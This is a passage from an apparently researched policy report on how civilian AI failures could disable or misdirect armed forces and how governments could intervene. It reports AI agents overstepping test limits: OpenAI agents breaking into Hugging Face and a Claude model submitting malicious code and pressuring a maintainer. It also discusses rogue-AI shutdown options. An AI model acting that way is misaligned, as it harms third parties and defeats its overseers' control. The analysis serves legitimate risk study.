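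The time it takes to contain a mistake is a better test of how much control an AI system has than its job description. *SoK* counts this time from the first unsafe action until someone confirms that the danger is over, including the time spent checking the alarm and getting approval to act. If an agent made ten changes a minute and staff needed 15 minutes to stop it, they would have 150 changes to examine, and the agent would have been in control for those 15 minutes regardless of its permissions.

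Operators' documents may also omit some of the AI in use. Staff sometimes use public chatbots for troubleshooting or code without telling anyone, which *SoK* calls "shadow AI". For example, a dispatcher might paste an alarm into a chatbot and get advice from a system that is not listed in any inventory.

The survey has less evidence on how failures spread. Only 23 of the sources it coded dealt with AI failures crossing from one system to another, compared with 157 on new AI capabilities for attack and defence. Its account of a failure spreading from a utility to other services is therefore mostly reasoning about what could happen.

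### The outages of November 2026

Several large organisations lost services within a week in November 2026, and many people suspected AI. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) collected the explanations in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other office services worldwide | A hidden defect in a network fix begun in the summer |
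| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | All departures nationwide, for over four hours | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments, which were delayed | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store and other services | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Internal network for classified communication | Maintenance |

Microsoft said that neither AI nor agents caused its outage. The government and the companies found no evidence that the failures were connected or that hackers caused them. In *Outages keep piling up*, Whittaker (2026) blames decades of ageing technology and underinvestment, and notes that big outages are almost never attacks.

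The NSA's outage matters most here because the agency is part of the Pentagon. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said staff had been patching flaws in PHP, a common programming language, and some systems did not come back up afterwards. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources for the same explanation. The disruption lasted three days. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) cites two people familiar with the situation who said it did not harm intelligence operations at the agency's Georgia site, which focuses on the Middle East.

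AI had a part in this, though probably an indirect one. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, which led to urgent calls for updates. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reports that it was not known during the outage whether AI or a person had found the flaw the NSA was patching.

Even if AI found the flaw, nobody had lost control of an AI system. Researchers chose to look for flaws, and NSA staff chose to install the fixes. In no account did an AI system have any authority over the agency's network, so the second of the four links was missing as well as the third. On the broader account of Chin and colleagues, the NSA might have lost control of an internal network for three days, but it kept control of its intelligence work.

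The indirect effect could still weaken an armed force. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former security officials warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly makes downtime more likely. If an agency has to patch 50 systems in a week, and each has a 2 percent chance of failing to restart, the chance that at least one fails is about 64 percent. Other agencies and their suppliers would be patching the same software that week, so a fallback might fail along with the system it was meant to replace.

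Waiting is also dangerous. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them. On the day the NSA's network failed, US authorities were already urging organisations to patch another flaw, which a start-up had used AI to help find in the Java language.

### Agents that left their tests

The best public evidence on the third link, loss of control, comes from AI developers and testers. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a real platform where companies share AI models.

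That same month, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and tried to pressure its maintainer.

Both incidents show that specialists can fail to direct AI agents, even in a test designed to study them. A utility with a few IT staff would probably not do better. The incidents are weaker evidence that people cannot stop such agents, because both tests ended. The conditions were also unusual, since both tests involved hacking and the British one gave the agent internet access with Anthropic's cyber safeguards turned off. An assistant that files maintenance requests is not asked to hack and should not have the access to do so.

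The incidents also suggest that an AI system's authority is not limited to what an operator grants, since neither Hugging Face nor the software project had permitted what the agents did. Many companies build on shared models and code, so an agent that corrupted either could affect a utility that had never installed an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report* judged in February 2026, before either incident, that current systems could not escape control in its severe sense. Neither incident was severe enough to overturn that judgement, but both make it less reassuring.

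### No known case against an armed force

The events closest to a civilian AI system disabling a military force each lack at least one part of that scenario. Kiro had authority over a live service, but it was a billing tool that no armed force is known to have needed. The NSA lost an internal network, but its own maintenance caused the outage. The agents in the July tests acted against their operators' intentions, but not against a service that a military is known to have depended on.

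The absence of a case is only moderate evidence of safety. Armed forces seldom publish failures of this kind, and AI agents have had permission to change live systems for only a short time. A company may also attribute such an event to another cause. Amazon classed its December outage as a user's mistake in setting permissions, and a utility that lost a substation in the same way could reasonably call it user error too.

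## Could a civilian AI failure misdirect military force, or only disable it?

A civilian AI failure could misdirect a military force, but there is much less evidence for this than for the risk of disabling one. A force might act on wrong civilian data, such as an outdated record of who owns a ship. An automated scheduler might give scarce power, computing or transport to users that commanders would have put last. Leaders might also blame a foreign government for damage that a runaway AI system had done. No known case of any of these began with civilian AI, so the evidence comes from similar mistakes with other causes.

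### Wrong data

In January 2024 the Houthis, Iranian-backed militants who control much of Yemen, fired a missile at a Panama-flagged tanker off Aden. *Houthis Mistakenly Target Tanker Carrying Russian Oil* (Makary and Ehab, 2024) reports that the missile landed 400 to 500 metres away and hurt nobody. The tanker was carrying oil from Russia, which had condemned the previous night's American and British air strikes on the Houthis. The maritime security firm Ambrey concluded that the Houthis had relied on outdated public information, because a shipping database still linked the tanker to Britain. Ambrey counted this as the Houthis' second such mistake, though it inferred the cause from outside and could be wrong.

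An AI system that maintained a shipping database could cause the same error if it entered a wrong owner, position or destination, a military planner copied the entry, and nobody checked it against another source before the force acted. The system would need only the authority to change the record. Unlike a flawed model inside Maven, it would not need access to any military computer.

The positions ships report can be wrong too. Large ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and usually get the position from satellite navigation. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, false navigation signals disrupted traffic in the Strait of Hormuz. Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* describes supertankers that seemed to circle over land and container ships that seemed to drift through a nuclear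 power plant.

Nobody would believe those positions for long. But *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that ships off the United Arab Emirates falsely appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards the strait. An experienced crew can often navigate by sight, but *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (Radionavigation Laboratory, 2026) points out that the ship's AIS keeps broadcasting the false position to everyone else. A distant headquarters would therefore still see the ship in the wrong place.

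Crews also miss navigation errors. The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025, and several analysts blamed false satellite signals, though the owner has not confirmed this. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* explains that a team relying on electronic charts may see no immediate sign that anything is wrong.

Someone has also faked warships' tracks. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* confirms false positions for 15 naval vessels from seven countries and finds the same suspicious pattern for nearly a hundred American and European ones. In June 2021, AIS data put the British destroyer HMS Defender within a few kilometres of Russia's naval base at Sevastopol, while a live webcam showed it in port in Odesa (Radionavigation Laboratory, *UK Warship victim of Russian Cyberattack*,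 2021). No navy seems to have fired on a ship because of a false track, probably because navies also have radar, aircraft and reports from their own crews. The Houthis may have had fewer ways to check a ship's position.

Time signals already have good checks. In December 2025 a windstorm cut power to the laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, where the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps official US time. A backup generator failed, some atomic clocks lost their connection to the system that distributes time, and official time fell 4.8 microseconds behind. A radio signal travels about 1.4 kilometres in that interval, so equipment that calculates distance from a signal's travel time could be wrong by that much. NIST warned its most demanding users, who had access to other timekeeping networks, according to Michigan Public's *How a power outage in Colorado caused U.S. official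 time to be* (2025). GPS takes its time from the US Naval Observatory, which has its own clocks.

Cargo records are harder to check because few people see inside a sealed container. John Hamre, then US deputy defense secretary, described a similar problem in 1998, saying that if a hacker changed every tenth number in the Pentagon's telephone directory, staff would need several days to work out why calls were not getting through (Kozaryn (1998), in *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*). If one container in ten has the wrong contents listed, dock staff who open 20 at random have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one error. If only one in 200 is wrong, and it might be the one holding the ammunition, the chance falls below 10 percent.

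Comparing the carrier's list with the sender's packing list would catch more errors, unless the same software produced both. There seems to be no public case of a wrong civilian cargo record misdirecting a military operation.

### Rationing against military priorities

In a sudden shortage, software often determines who loses supply, because people react too slowly. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a power line in Cambridgeshire, and Britain's grid lost at least 2,000 megawatts of generation while holding only about 1,000 in reserve. Automatic relays then cut off more than a million customers to stop the whole grid from failing.

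Those customers included two hospitals and Newcastle airport, all of which had backup power. Every customer was back on the grid within 45 minutes. E3C's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a review by government, the regulator and industry, found that the relays had worked broadly as expected. The rules did not require network companies to protect essential services, and there was no agreed definition of an essential service. In Scotland, a wrong setting also disconnected customers who should have stayed connected under the rules.

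A scheduler can work as designed and still harm the military if nobody has specified which customers matter. Rationing can also make the shortage worse. During the Texas winter storm of 2021, most of the gas facilities that investigators surveyed were not on the list of customers to protect. Grid operators cut power to some of them, which reduced the supply of gas to power stations, according to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021). Frozen equipment also did much of the damage, so the investigators could not separate the two effects exactly.

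Rationing affected the military in that storm, but the military also helped ease the shortage. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force bases take the load off commercial grid* describes bases that switched to their own generators to leave more power for civilians. Altus Air Force Base in Oklahoma freed 4.5 megawatts this way, and an Army hospital in San Antonio also switched to its own generators without interrupting patient care.

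Cloud providers ration computing as well. When demand jumped in March 2020, Microsoft promised new capacity first to emergency and health services, "critical government infrastructure" and remote workers. It did not name the armed forces, though they might have qualified as government infrastructure. It also limited some resources for new subscriptions, but customers could ask a person to raise the limit. Microsoft reported no significant disruption.

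An AI that schedules power cuts for a utility might rank customers in an order that nobody chose. If it learned to keep the utility's penalty payments low, and a data centre's contract set a penalty five times as high as a military base's, it would black out the base first. That would be a design mistake rather than a loss of control, as long as staff could overrule it.

Checks on rationing have to be in place before a shortage. The military can give its suppliers a ranked list of sites, rehearse a shortage with them, and ensure a person can overrule the scheduler. The list should include civilian sites the base relies on, such as the local water pumps. But commanders dislike revealing which sites matter most, so the scheduler may never get the information it needs.

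Rationing usually disables a unit rather than misdirecting it. It misdirects the force as a whole only in that the units still working are not the ones a commander would have chosen. For example, if a ship sails with spare tyres and leaves the missiles on the pier, the supply system is working but supporting the wrong task.

### Blaming the wrong party

An AI failure could also start a conflict in which a fully working military attacks a country that had nothing to do with the failure. If the failure damaged civilian systems during a crisis and nobody knew the cause, leaders would suspect their opponent in that crisis and might order an attack before investigators had finished.

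The Pentagon came close to such a mistake in February 1998. Intruders got into at least 11 of its unclassified systems as about 2,000 Marines were deploying to the Persian Gulf, where the United States was threatening to strike Iraq. They had reached logistics systems needed to send forces abroad. Investigators traced part of their route through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, one of the few gateways into Iraq (National Security Archive, 2023). Hamre told President Bill Clinton that these might be the first shots of a cyber war, perhaps by Iraq (The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*).

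The intruders were two 16-year-olds in California and a teenager in Israel who was guiding them. Hamre later said that officials were convinced after about a week that they were probably dealing with hackers, but identifying them took about three weeks. The United States did not retaliate against Iraq for the intrusions. Officials had time to investigate because the teenagers did little damage, and they would have had less time if people had been dying.

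AI could make the cause harder to find. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in of July 2026, it did not know whose model was running the agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an "attacker" and suggests that it had used either a jailbroken commercial model or a freely available one. OpenAI said five days later that the agents were its own (Willison, 2026). The fastest way to identify the cause may therefore be for the developer to examine its own logs and admit what it finds, though a company might hesitate to do so if people had died.

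Governments do not always assume that an outage is an attack. US officials insisted that hackers were not responsible for the November 2026 outages, even as public fear of a cyberattack grew, according to ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026).

In a crisis, leaders are more likely to conclude from the same evidence that an outage was an attack. Suppose that one large outage in 50 is an attack, and that investigators find a trail to a foreign server in 80 percent of attacks and 10 percent of accidents. If they find such a trail, the chance of an attack is only about 14 percent. But if leaders in a crisis start out believing that the chance is one in four, the same trail raises it to 73 percent. Their starting belief may be reasonable, since enemies do attack at such times, but it makes an accident during a crisis easy to mistake for an attack.

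### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND has tested how officials might respond when they do not know whether an AI system is to blame. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025. Participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

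| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior US officials ("principals") | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power companies. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents, which have spread around the world and begun taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

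The main result is that the response participants wanted depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to mobilise quickly to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. They did not think the United States could do both. Blaming China by mistake would direct the armed forces against the wrong opponent and lose the partner participants thought they needed most. All four groups said it would help to set up a back channel to Beijing in advance.

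Participants also looked for actions that would be right whoever was responsible. They named strengthening cyber defences for critical infrastructure and for military command and communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These steps would give more time to find the cause. But they also said that if they feared further attacks, they would favour a more aggressive response, which could shorten that time.

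Every group wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it on a large scale. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or what to unplug first. They would have needed help from the companies, some of them foreign, that made and ran the machines. Some participants thought an off switch would have to be physical, because a compromised machine might ignore a command. They also worried about what a shutdown would do to the public.

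### What four exercises can and cannot establish

Four runs with 50 people are a small sample, and 33 of the 50 were analysts rather than current or former officials. Even if RAND had picked the groups at random, four unanimous results would be compatible with just under half of all such groups agreeing. RAND invited people partly because they worked on AI policy, so they may have been more willing than most officials to believe in a rogue AI. The team also changed the scenario slightly between runs.

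The first turn hid the attacker's identity and asked participants how to deal with that uncertainty, so it is not surprising that they wanted to know who was responsible. RAND does not report how many groups would have acted against China before learning the truth, which is the result that would matter most for judging whether a failure could misdirect force.

The exercises also cannot show how likely such a crisis is, because the scenario assumes that people have already lost control of the AI agents. Smith and colleagues write that they chose to emphasise the risk of losing control and that it is unclear what form this would take. The conflict between the two responses is still believable, since it follows from what each response involves and does not depend on a head count.

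*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes newer RAND exercises where senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced a crisis involving criminal misuse of an AI model. The participants had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they faced instead of responding to it. This gives limited support to the earlier findings, but it is not independent evidence about blaming China for a rogue AI, because the European scenario involved no loss of control and RAND used the same basic method.

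### Which danger has the best support?

The evidence that civilian failures can disable a force is much stronger than the evidence that they can misdirect one. Incirlik air base flew fewer combat missions after it lost grid power, and Ukrainian drone units lost their video feeds when Starlink failed. The closest case of misdirection is a missile that missed a tanker off Yemen, and the explanation for it is one security firm's inference.

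Wrong data is still the best supported of the three dangers as a way to misdirect force, because a force seems to have acted on it and false ship positions are common. Automatic rationing is better documented overall, but mainly as a way to disable force. The only evidence for misattribution is the near miss of 1998 and exercises in which RAND made a rogue AI part of the scenario. Misattribution could do the most harm, however, since one wrong accusation could start a war. Some of the precautions, such as a channel to Beijing and a rule that developers report accidents quickly, are modest enough to justify on thin evidence.

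## Can governments take over or shut down civilian infrastructure in time?

A government can order a civilian company to restore a service within hours, but such an order helps most when the company could restore the service and refuses to. A utility that had lost control of an AI system would want to comply but couldn't. Some of the strongest American powers also require a war or a malicious act, and a runaway AI system may not count as either. Shutting the system down is even harder, because doing so could cut off services the armed forces need.

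### What American law allows

Five powers cover most of the civilian services that a deploying brigade uses.

| Power | Who decides | What it covers | How long it lasts | Last used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | The president, who has delegated it to several departments | Contracts for goods and services | No fixed limit, but Congress has to keep renewing the act | In constant use for military purchases |
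| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | The secretary of energy | Generating, delivering and transmitting electricity | The emergency, or 90 days at a time if the order conflicts with environmental law | Repeatedly since May 2025 |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | The secretary of energy, once the president has declared a grid security emergency in writing | Emergency measures to protect or restore critical parts of the grid | 15 days at a time | Apparently never |
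| Communications Act, section 706 | The president | Closing or taking over radio stations and wire networks | For wire networks, up to six months after the war or threat of war ends | Second World War |
| Ship requisition, Title 46, section 56301 | The secretary of transportation, after a presidential proclamation | Ships that are American-owned or American-registered | The period of the proclaimed emergency | Mainly in the Second World War |

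Title I of the Defense Production Act contains two powers of very different strength (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). The weaker one lets the government put its orders ahead of those from a company's other customers, and the Pentagon uses it routinely, even for software. The stronger one lets the president allocate goods, services and facilities, or make a company accept a contract. The government used it to ration metals in the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but it remains largely untested.

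A base could use a priority order to get replacement breakers before other buyers, but it could not use the act to take over the utility. The original 1950 act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Title III, which presidents have used often in recent years, only lets the government offer companies money. In October 2026, for example, the government announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

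Most of the act is due to expire on 11 December 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding bill, sets that date for the act and for the 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats with the government. The bill became law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) reported on 30 November that Congress had only a few working days left to pass another stopgap.

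The act also lapsed in October and November 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that during a lapse, agencies cannot sign new priority contracts but can arguably still place priority orders under existing umbrella contracts. A base whose supplier had no such contract would have to wait behind customers who ordered earlier.

A House bill would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031 but narrow Title I. The president could use the priority power only after declaring a national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). This requirement would add a step in a fast-moving crisis, though a president can declare a national emergency in minutes. The bill (House of Representatives, 2026) would also limit government control of the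 civilian supply of any material to one year, plus up to 180 days. A committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but by August nobody had introduced a Senate version.

### Two powers over the grid, and a gap between them

Section 202(c) is the more useful power if nobody knows why the electricity has failed. The energy secretary can act without notice or a hearing, and the law's list of emergencies ends with "or other causes", which should cover faulty software. In May 2025, eight days before a Michigan coal plant was due to close, the Energy Department used Section 202(c) to keep it open. The order could work because the plant still had its staff and fuel.

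Section 202(c) may not bind every utility that serves a base. The Federal Power Act exempts most electric cooperatives from this part of the law, except for a list of sections that includes 215A but not 202(c). It is therefore arguable whether a 202(c) order could compel a cooperative like the one at Fort Stewart, although a cooperative that wanted to help would probably comply.

Congress added section 215A in 2015 partly to protect the military's power supply. It created a category called defense critical electric infrastructure, meaning civilian equipment that supplies a designated defence facility. But the president can declare a grid security emergency only for a physical attack, a geomagnetic storm, an electromagnetic pulse or a malicious act by electronic means. A program that opened breakers because of a bad update would not qualify. If an AI system opened them in pursuit of its own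 goals, lawyers would have to decide whether software can act maliciously. The president could assume hackers were responsible and declare an emergency, but that would risk blaming a foreign government for an accident.

The defence category has a second gap, because it covers only the 48 contiguous states and Washington, D.C. It excludes the lines that supply the Navy on Guam and in Hawaii, although those islands are among the most likely places for an attack on a base's power.

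Even on the mainland, the government has done little with the category. Dockery and colleagues write that the Pentagon and the Energy Department designated a set of critical facilities in 2019 and signed an agreement to work together in September 2020, but have not put it into practice. So far the designation mostly keeps secret which lines and substations matter. This secrecy makes attacks harder, but it might also keep repair crews from knowing which substation to visit first.

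### Closing networks and taking ships

Under Section 706 of the Communications Act, the president can close or take over radio stations, which might include satellite ground stations, in any proclaimed national emergency. The president can do the same to wire networks, which carry most internet traffic, only if there is "a state or threat of war involving the United States". A runaway AI system in a commercial data centre would not obviously meet that test. It is also unclear whether a data centre counts as part of a wire network, because the law dates from 1934 and Congress added the power over wires in 1942.

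The power to requisition ships is clearer, and the government has to pay the owners. It adds little to the advance agreements many carriers have already signed, except that it also covers American owners who haven't signed one. It does not cover foreign-flagged ships owned by foreign companies.

### Britain and Germany

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 fits an AI failure better than the American laws do, because it covers serious disruption of energy, communications or transport, whatever the cause. Ministers can use its emergency powers only if they conclude that existing laws would be too slow or too weak. The King then makes emergency regulations on their advice, or a senior minister makes them if there is no time to involve the King. The regulations can allow the government to requisition property and order people to act. Parliament must approve them within seven days of receiving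 them, and each set lasts at most 30 days. No government has used these powers, even during the pandemic.

Britain's Communications Act 2003 also lets ministers direct the regulator to suspend a network provider's service to protect public safety or national security. They can do this without a war or the threat of one.

Germany's main mobilisation laws cover more but are harder to trigger. The Bundestag first has to declare a "state of tension" by a two-thirds majority, which it has never done, or release particular powers by a separate vote. The government can then direct transport and production, and can require people to work in essential jobs such as energy supply. The power to require work matters because a port like Bremerhaven is of little use without crane drivers, and orders to companies cannot fix a shortage of them.

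Germany's energy law requires no such vote. In September 2022 the government put the German business of Rosneft, a Russian oil company, under a federal agency's control for six months, then repeatedly extended the arrangement. The business held shares in three refineries, which kept running because their employees stayed.

Britain's ship requisitions in 1982 succeeded for much the same reason. On 4 April, two days after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, the government authorised itself to take merchant ships. Five days later the liner *Canberra* sailed with troops and its own civilian crew aboard. When President Harry Truman seized the American railroads in 1950 to prevent a strike, the companies' managers and workers likewise kept the trains running. In all three cases the equipment worked and the obstacle was an owner, a union or a contract. Taking over a utility would not fix a runaway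 control system.

### An order to restore power to a base, hour by hour

Suppose an electric cooperative supplies a military base through two of its twelve substations and uses an AI program to open and close breakers. One night the program cuts power to the base. The timings below are invented but seem plausible for a prepared utility. A relay here is a device that opens a breaker when it detects a fault.

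| Hour | At the cooperative | In government |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dispatchers close the breakers, and the program opens them again | The base starts its generators |
| 1 | Staff disconnect the program, but can't trust screens that run on the same software | The base commander, who cannot give the cooperative orders, calls the Army |
| 3 | Managers call in line crews and look for printed relay settings | The Pentagon asks the Energy Department for an order |
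| 6 | Crews are working at a substation that serves a hospital | Lawyers rule out section 215A because nobody can show a malicious act, and draft an order under 202(c) |
| 8 | The order arrives, and crews leave for the base's substations | The Pentagon places a priority order for new controllers |
| 11 | Crews have set the breakers to ignore remote commands and are checking the relays | The controller manufacturer has three hours left to accept or refuse |
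| 12 | The base has grid power again | Officials start work on the next order |

The order sent the crews to the base sooner and gave the cooperative a defensible reason for making the hospital wait. If the base and the cooperative had agreed on priorities beforehand, the crews could have left for the base five hours earlier. The manufacturer's deadline comes from Commerce Department rules, which allow at least six hours to answer a priority order after a disaster. Even after the manufacturer answers, delivering the controllers could take weeks.

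Without remote control, the cooperative would need staff on site to watch each substation. With two people on each of three shifts, the base's two substations would need 12 people a day. If the cooperative has 20 qualified staff, that leaves eight for the other ten substations, which would need 60. Either the surrounding towns, where most of the base's workers live, would stay without power, or the cooperative would have to reconnect a program it no longer trusts.

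Ukraine's experience suggests that 12 hours is not too optimistic. In December 2015 hackers opened breakers at three electricity distribution companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, switched the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. The companies then ran parts of their networks manually for months, because the hackers had also ruined equipment used for remote control. But these companies had staff used to manual switching and did not need a government order to begin. An American utility that has automated more and employs fewer people might take longer.

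Utility crews can enter a substation and operate it by hand, but a commercial cloud has no equivalent. If the provider's staff were locked out of the control plane, government officials would be locked out too, even with a valid order. Officials could cut power to the building, but this would shut down the military's applications along with the runaway AI system.

### The threat against Anthropic

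In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Some experts said this would be unprecedented, according to Grantham-Philips's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. President Joe Biden had applied the act to AI, but only to make developers report on their training and tests.

Rozenshtein separates two demands the government might have made. One was for the same model without the contract's ban on certain uses. The government would have argued that dropping a contract term does not change the product, and that the act lets the president allocate services on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Anthropic would have argued that its limits were part of the product and that it sold no version of Claude without them. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad wording arguably favours the government, but that neither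 side was certain to win.

The government could also have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in restrictions. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the act does not clearly let the government order one. By default, companies may reject priority orders for things they do not supply. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if courts treat a company's training choices as expression, a question they have not settled.

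The legal doubt helped the Pentagon at first because, as Rozenshtein pointed out on 25 February, Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behaviour. But Anthropic still refused, and the administration apparently dropped the threat in favour of the supply-chain-risk designation, Lawfare reported. The two measures were hard to reconcile, because the threat implied that the military could not do without Claude and the designation implied that it could not safely use it.

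Senators Warren and Kim also disliked the idea, and argued in *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA* that Congress had passed the act to mobilise the country's resources in emergencies. As the senior Democrats on the Senate committee and subcommittee that oversee the act, they can influence how Congress renews it.

The episode suggests that the act would do little against a loss of control. If a supplier's model began giving harmful advice, the military would need a corrected model, but the government's legal case is weakest when it tries to force a company to retrain one. Winning in court would not help if the engineers did not know how to correct the model. The act also deals much more with making companies produce than with making them stop. Because the allocation power covers "facilities", the government might try to claim a data centre and then switch it off,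 but no court has ruled on anything similar.

### Stopping a runaway system can cut off the forces

The least damaging way to stop a runaway AI system is to cut off only the machines it runs on. That works if staff know which machines those are and no essential service shares them. When Maersk shut down its systems to contain NotPetya, it also stopped shipments. Shutting down a military cloud would likewise stop the operations that depend on it.

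Suppose that isolating a data centre would shut down an air force's spare-parts system for one day, while leaving the centre connected might let the fault spread and shut the system down for 20 days. Isolation would then lose fewer days on average if the chance of spread is above 5 percent. The official deciding may know neither that chance nor that the air force uses the data centre. Losing the system for a day might also be trivial in peacetime but intolerable on the first day of a war, when both a malfunction and a false alarm would do the most damage.

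If copies of the AI system had spread around the world, the choices would be much worse. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, examines three extreme responses that the United States might be able to attempt alone and quickly: shutting down the internet, damaging electronics with nuclear explosions in space, and releasing another AI to hunt the first. The paper considers only an AI that threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to one data centre, so its pessimistic conclusions do not apply to them.

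Shutting down the internet would interrupt many of the services that a military response needs. Vermeer lists industrial control systems, finance, public safety and military functions among the things that depend on the internet. The shutdown might not work, because the internet was built to route around damage.

Officials could attack the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of the twelve are headquartered in the United States. But many networks keep their own copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. A capable AI could also avoid lookups by using the numerical addresses directly. Officials could also ask the largest network companies to withdraw the routes that direct traffic. But most of those companies are probably outside the United States, so the US government could not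 simply order them to comply.

Physically disconnecting the internet is harder, because more than 1,500 exchange points and some 600 active or planned undersea cables connect networks around the world. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. A rogue AI would still have some connections through satellites and private cables. The people trying to remove it would have to coordinate without the internet. A military with its own radios and satellites might manage this better than the companies whose engineers it needed.

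Using nuclear explosions to shut down infrastructure would do more harm to the power supply than almost any AI failure. An explosion less than 100 kilometres up produces a pulse that can damage electronics, but the strongest effects cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse, so data centres might survive while the grid around them failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack. Vermeer concludes that this approach may not be viable.

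A hunter AI would be more selective, but it is speculative and people could lose control of it too. Vermeer concludes that none of the three tools is likely to be reliable, which makes prevention and advance planning more important. That seems right even though the paper is a preliminary study by one person, because most of the difficulties it describes come from how the internet and nuclear weapons work, and more research would not remove them.

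### Plans made before the emergency

In 2025 and 2026, several groups proposed emergency plans for loss of control of AI. Somani and colleagues want AI developers to agree on when to escalate an incident and to practise doing so. They also want governments to consider mandatory reporting and to track large concentrations of computing power. Of these measures, reporting matters most for the armed forces. TRANSCOM learned of few cyber break-ins at its carriers even when its contracts required some reports, and a company that had lost control of its own software might have no duty to report it.

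For accidents, Gruetzemacher proposes "circuit-breakers", automatic measures that stop a system quickly and are easy to reset, like the trading halts on a stock exchange. For an AI system that works against its operators, officials would escalate step by step and would have to remove the threat completely before reconnecting anything. The proposal also includes physical shutdown controls, operable only by people, on energy infrastructure.

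Circuit-breakers suit military suppliers because they can act before officials have identified which law allows them to intervene. They will also trip by mistake. If 50 data centres each had one false alarm a year, a service would stop almost once a week on average. A supplier would need to know which military applications share a circuit-breaker, and the military would need a fallback for each application.

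Gruetzemacher argues that better fallbacks also make leaders more willing to order a shutdown, because they expect it to do less harm. An official might hesitate less to black out a county if the military base there could run on its own power. The argument is persuasive but has had little independent testing. Gruetzemacher was one of two peer reviewers of Vermeer's paper and builds on other work that Vermeer co-wrote.

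Governments may lack the information they need to use any of these plans, as participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises found. In the European exercises that Shamir and colleagues describe, officials had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was and had to rely on the AI developer's own account of the risk. Shamir and colleagues suggest using public contracts to get better information from developers. This should be easier for a defence ministry than for most customers because it buys so much.

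Dockery and colleagues propose that Congress add a priority for defence sites to the Federal Power Act, or give federal money for grid reliability only to states that recognise such a priority. The national association of state utility regulators has tried an approach that needs no new law. At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, it brought the base's electricity and gas suppliers together to identify priorities for investment. A similar meeting could also settle who drives to which substation if the control software fails.

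## Which military systems would keep working without civilian infrastructure?

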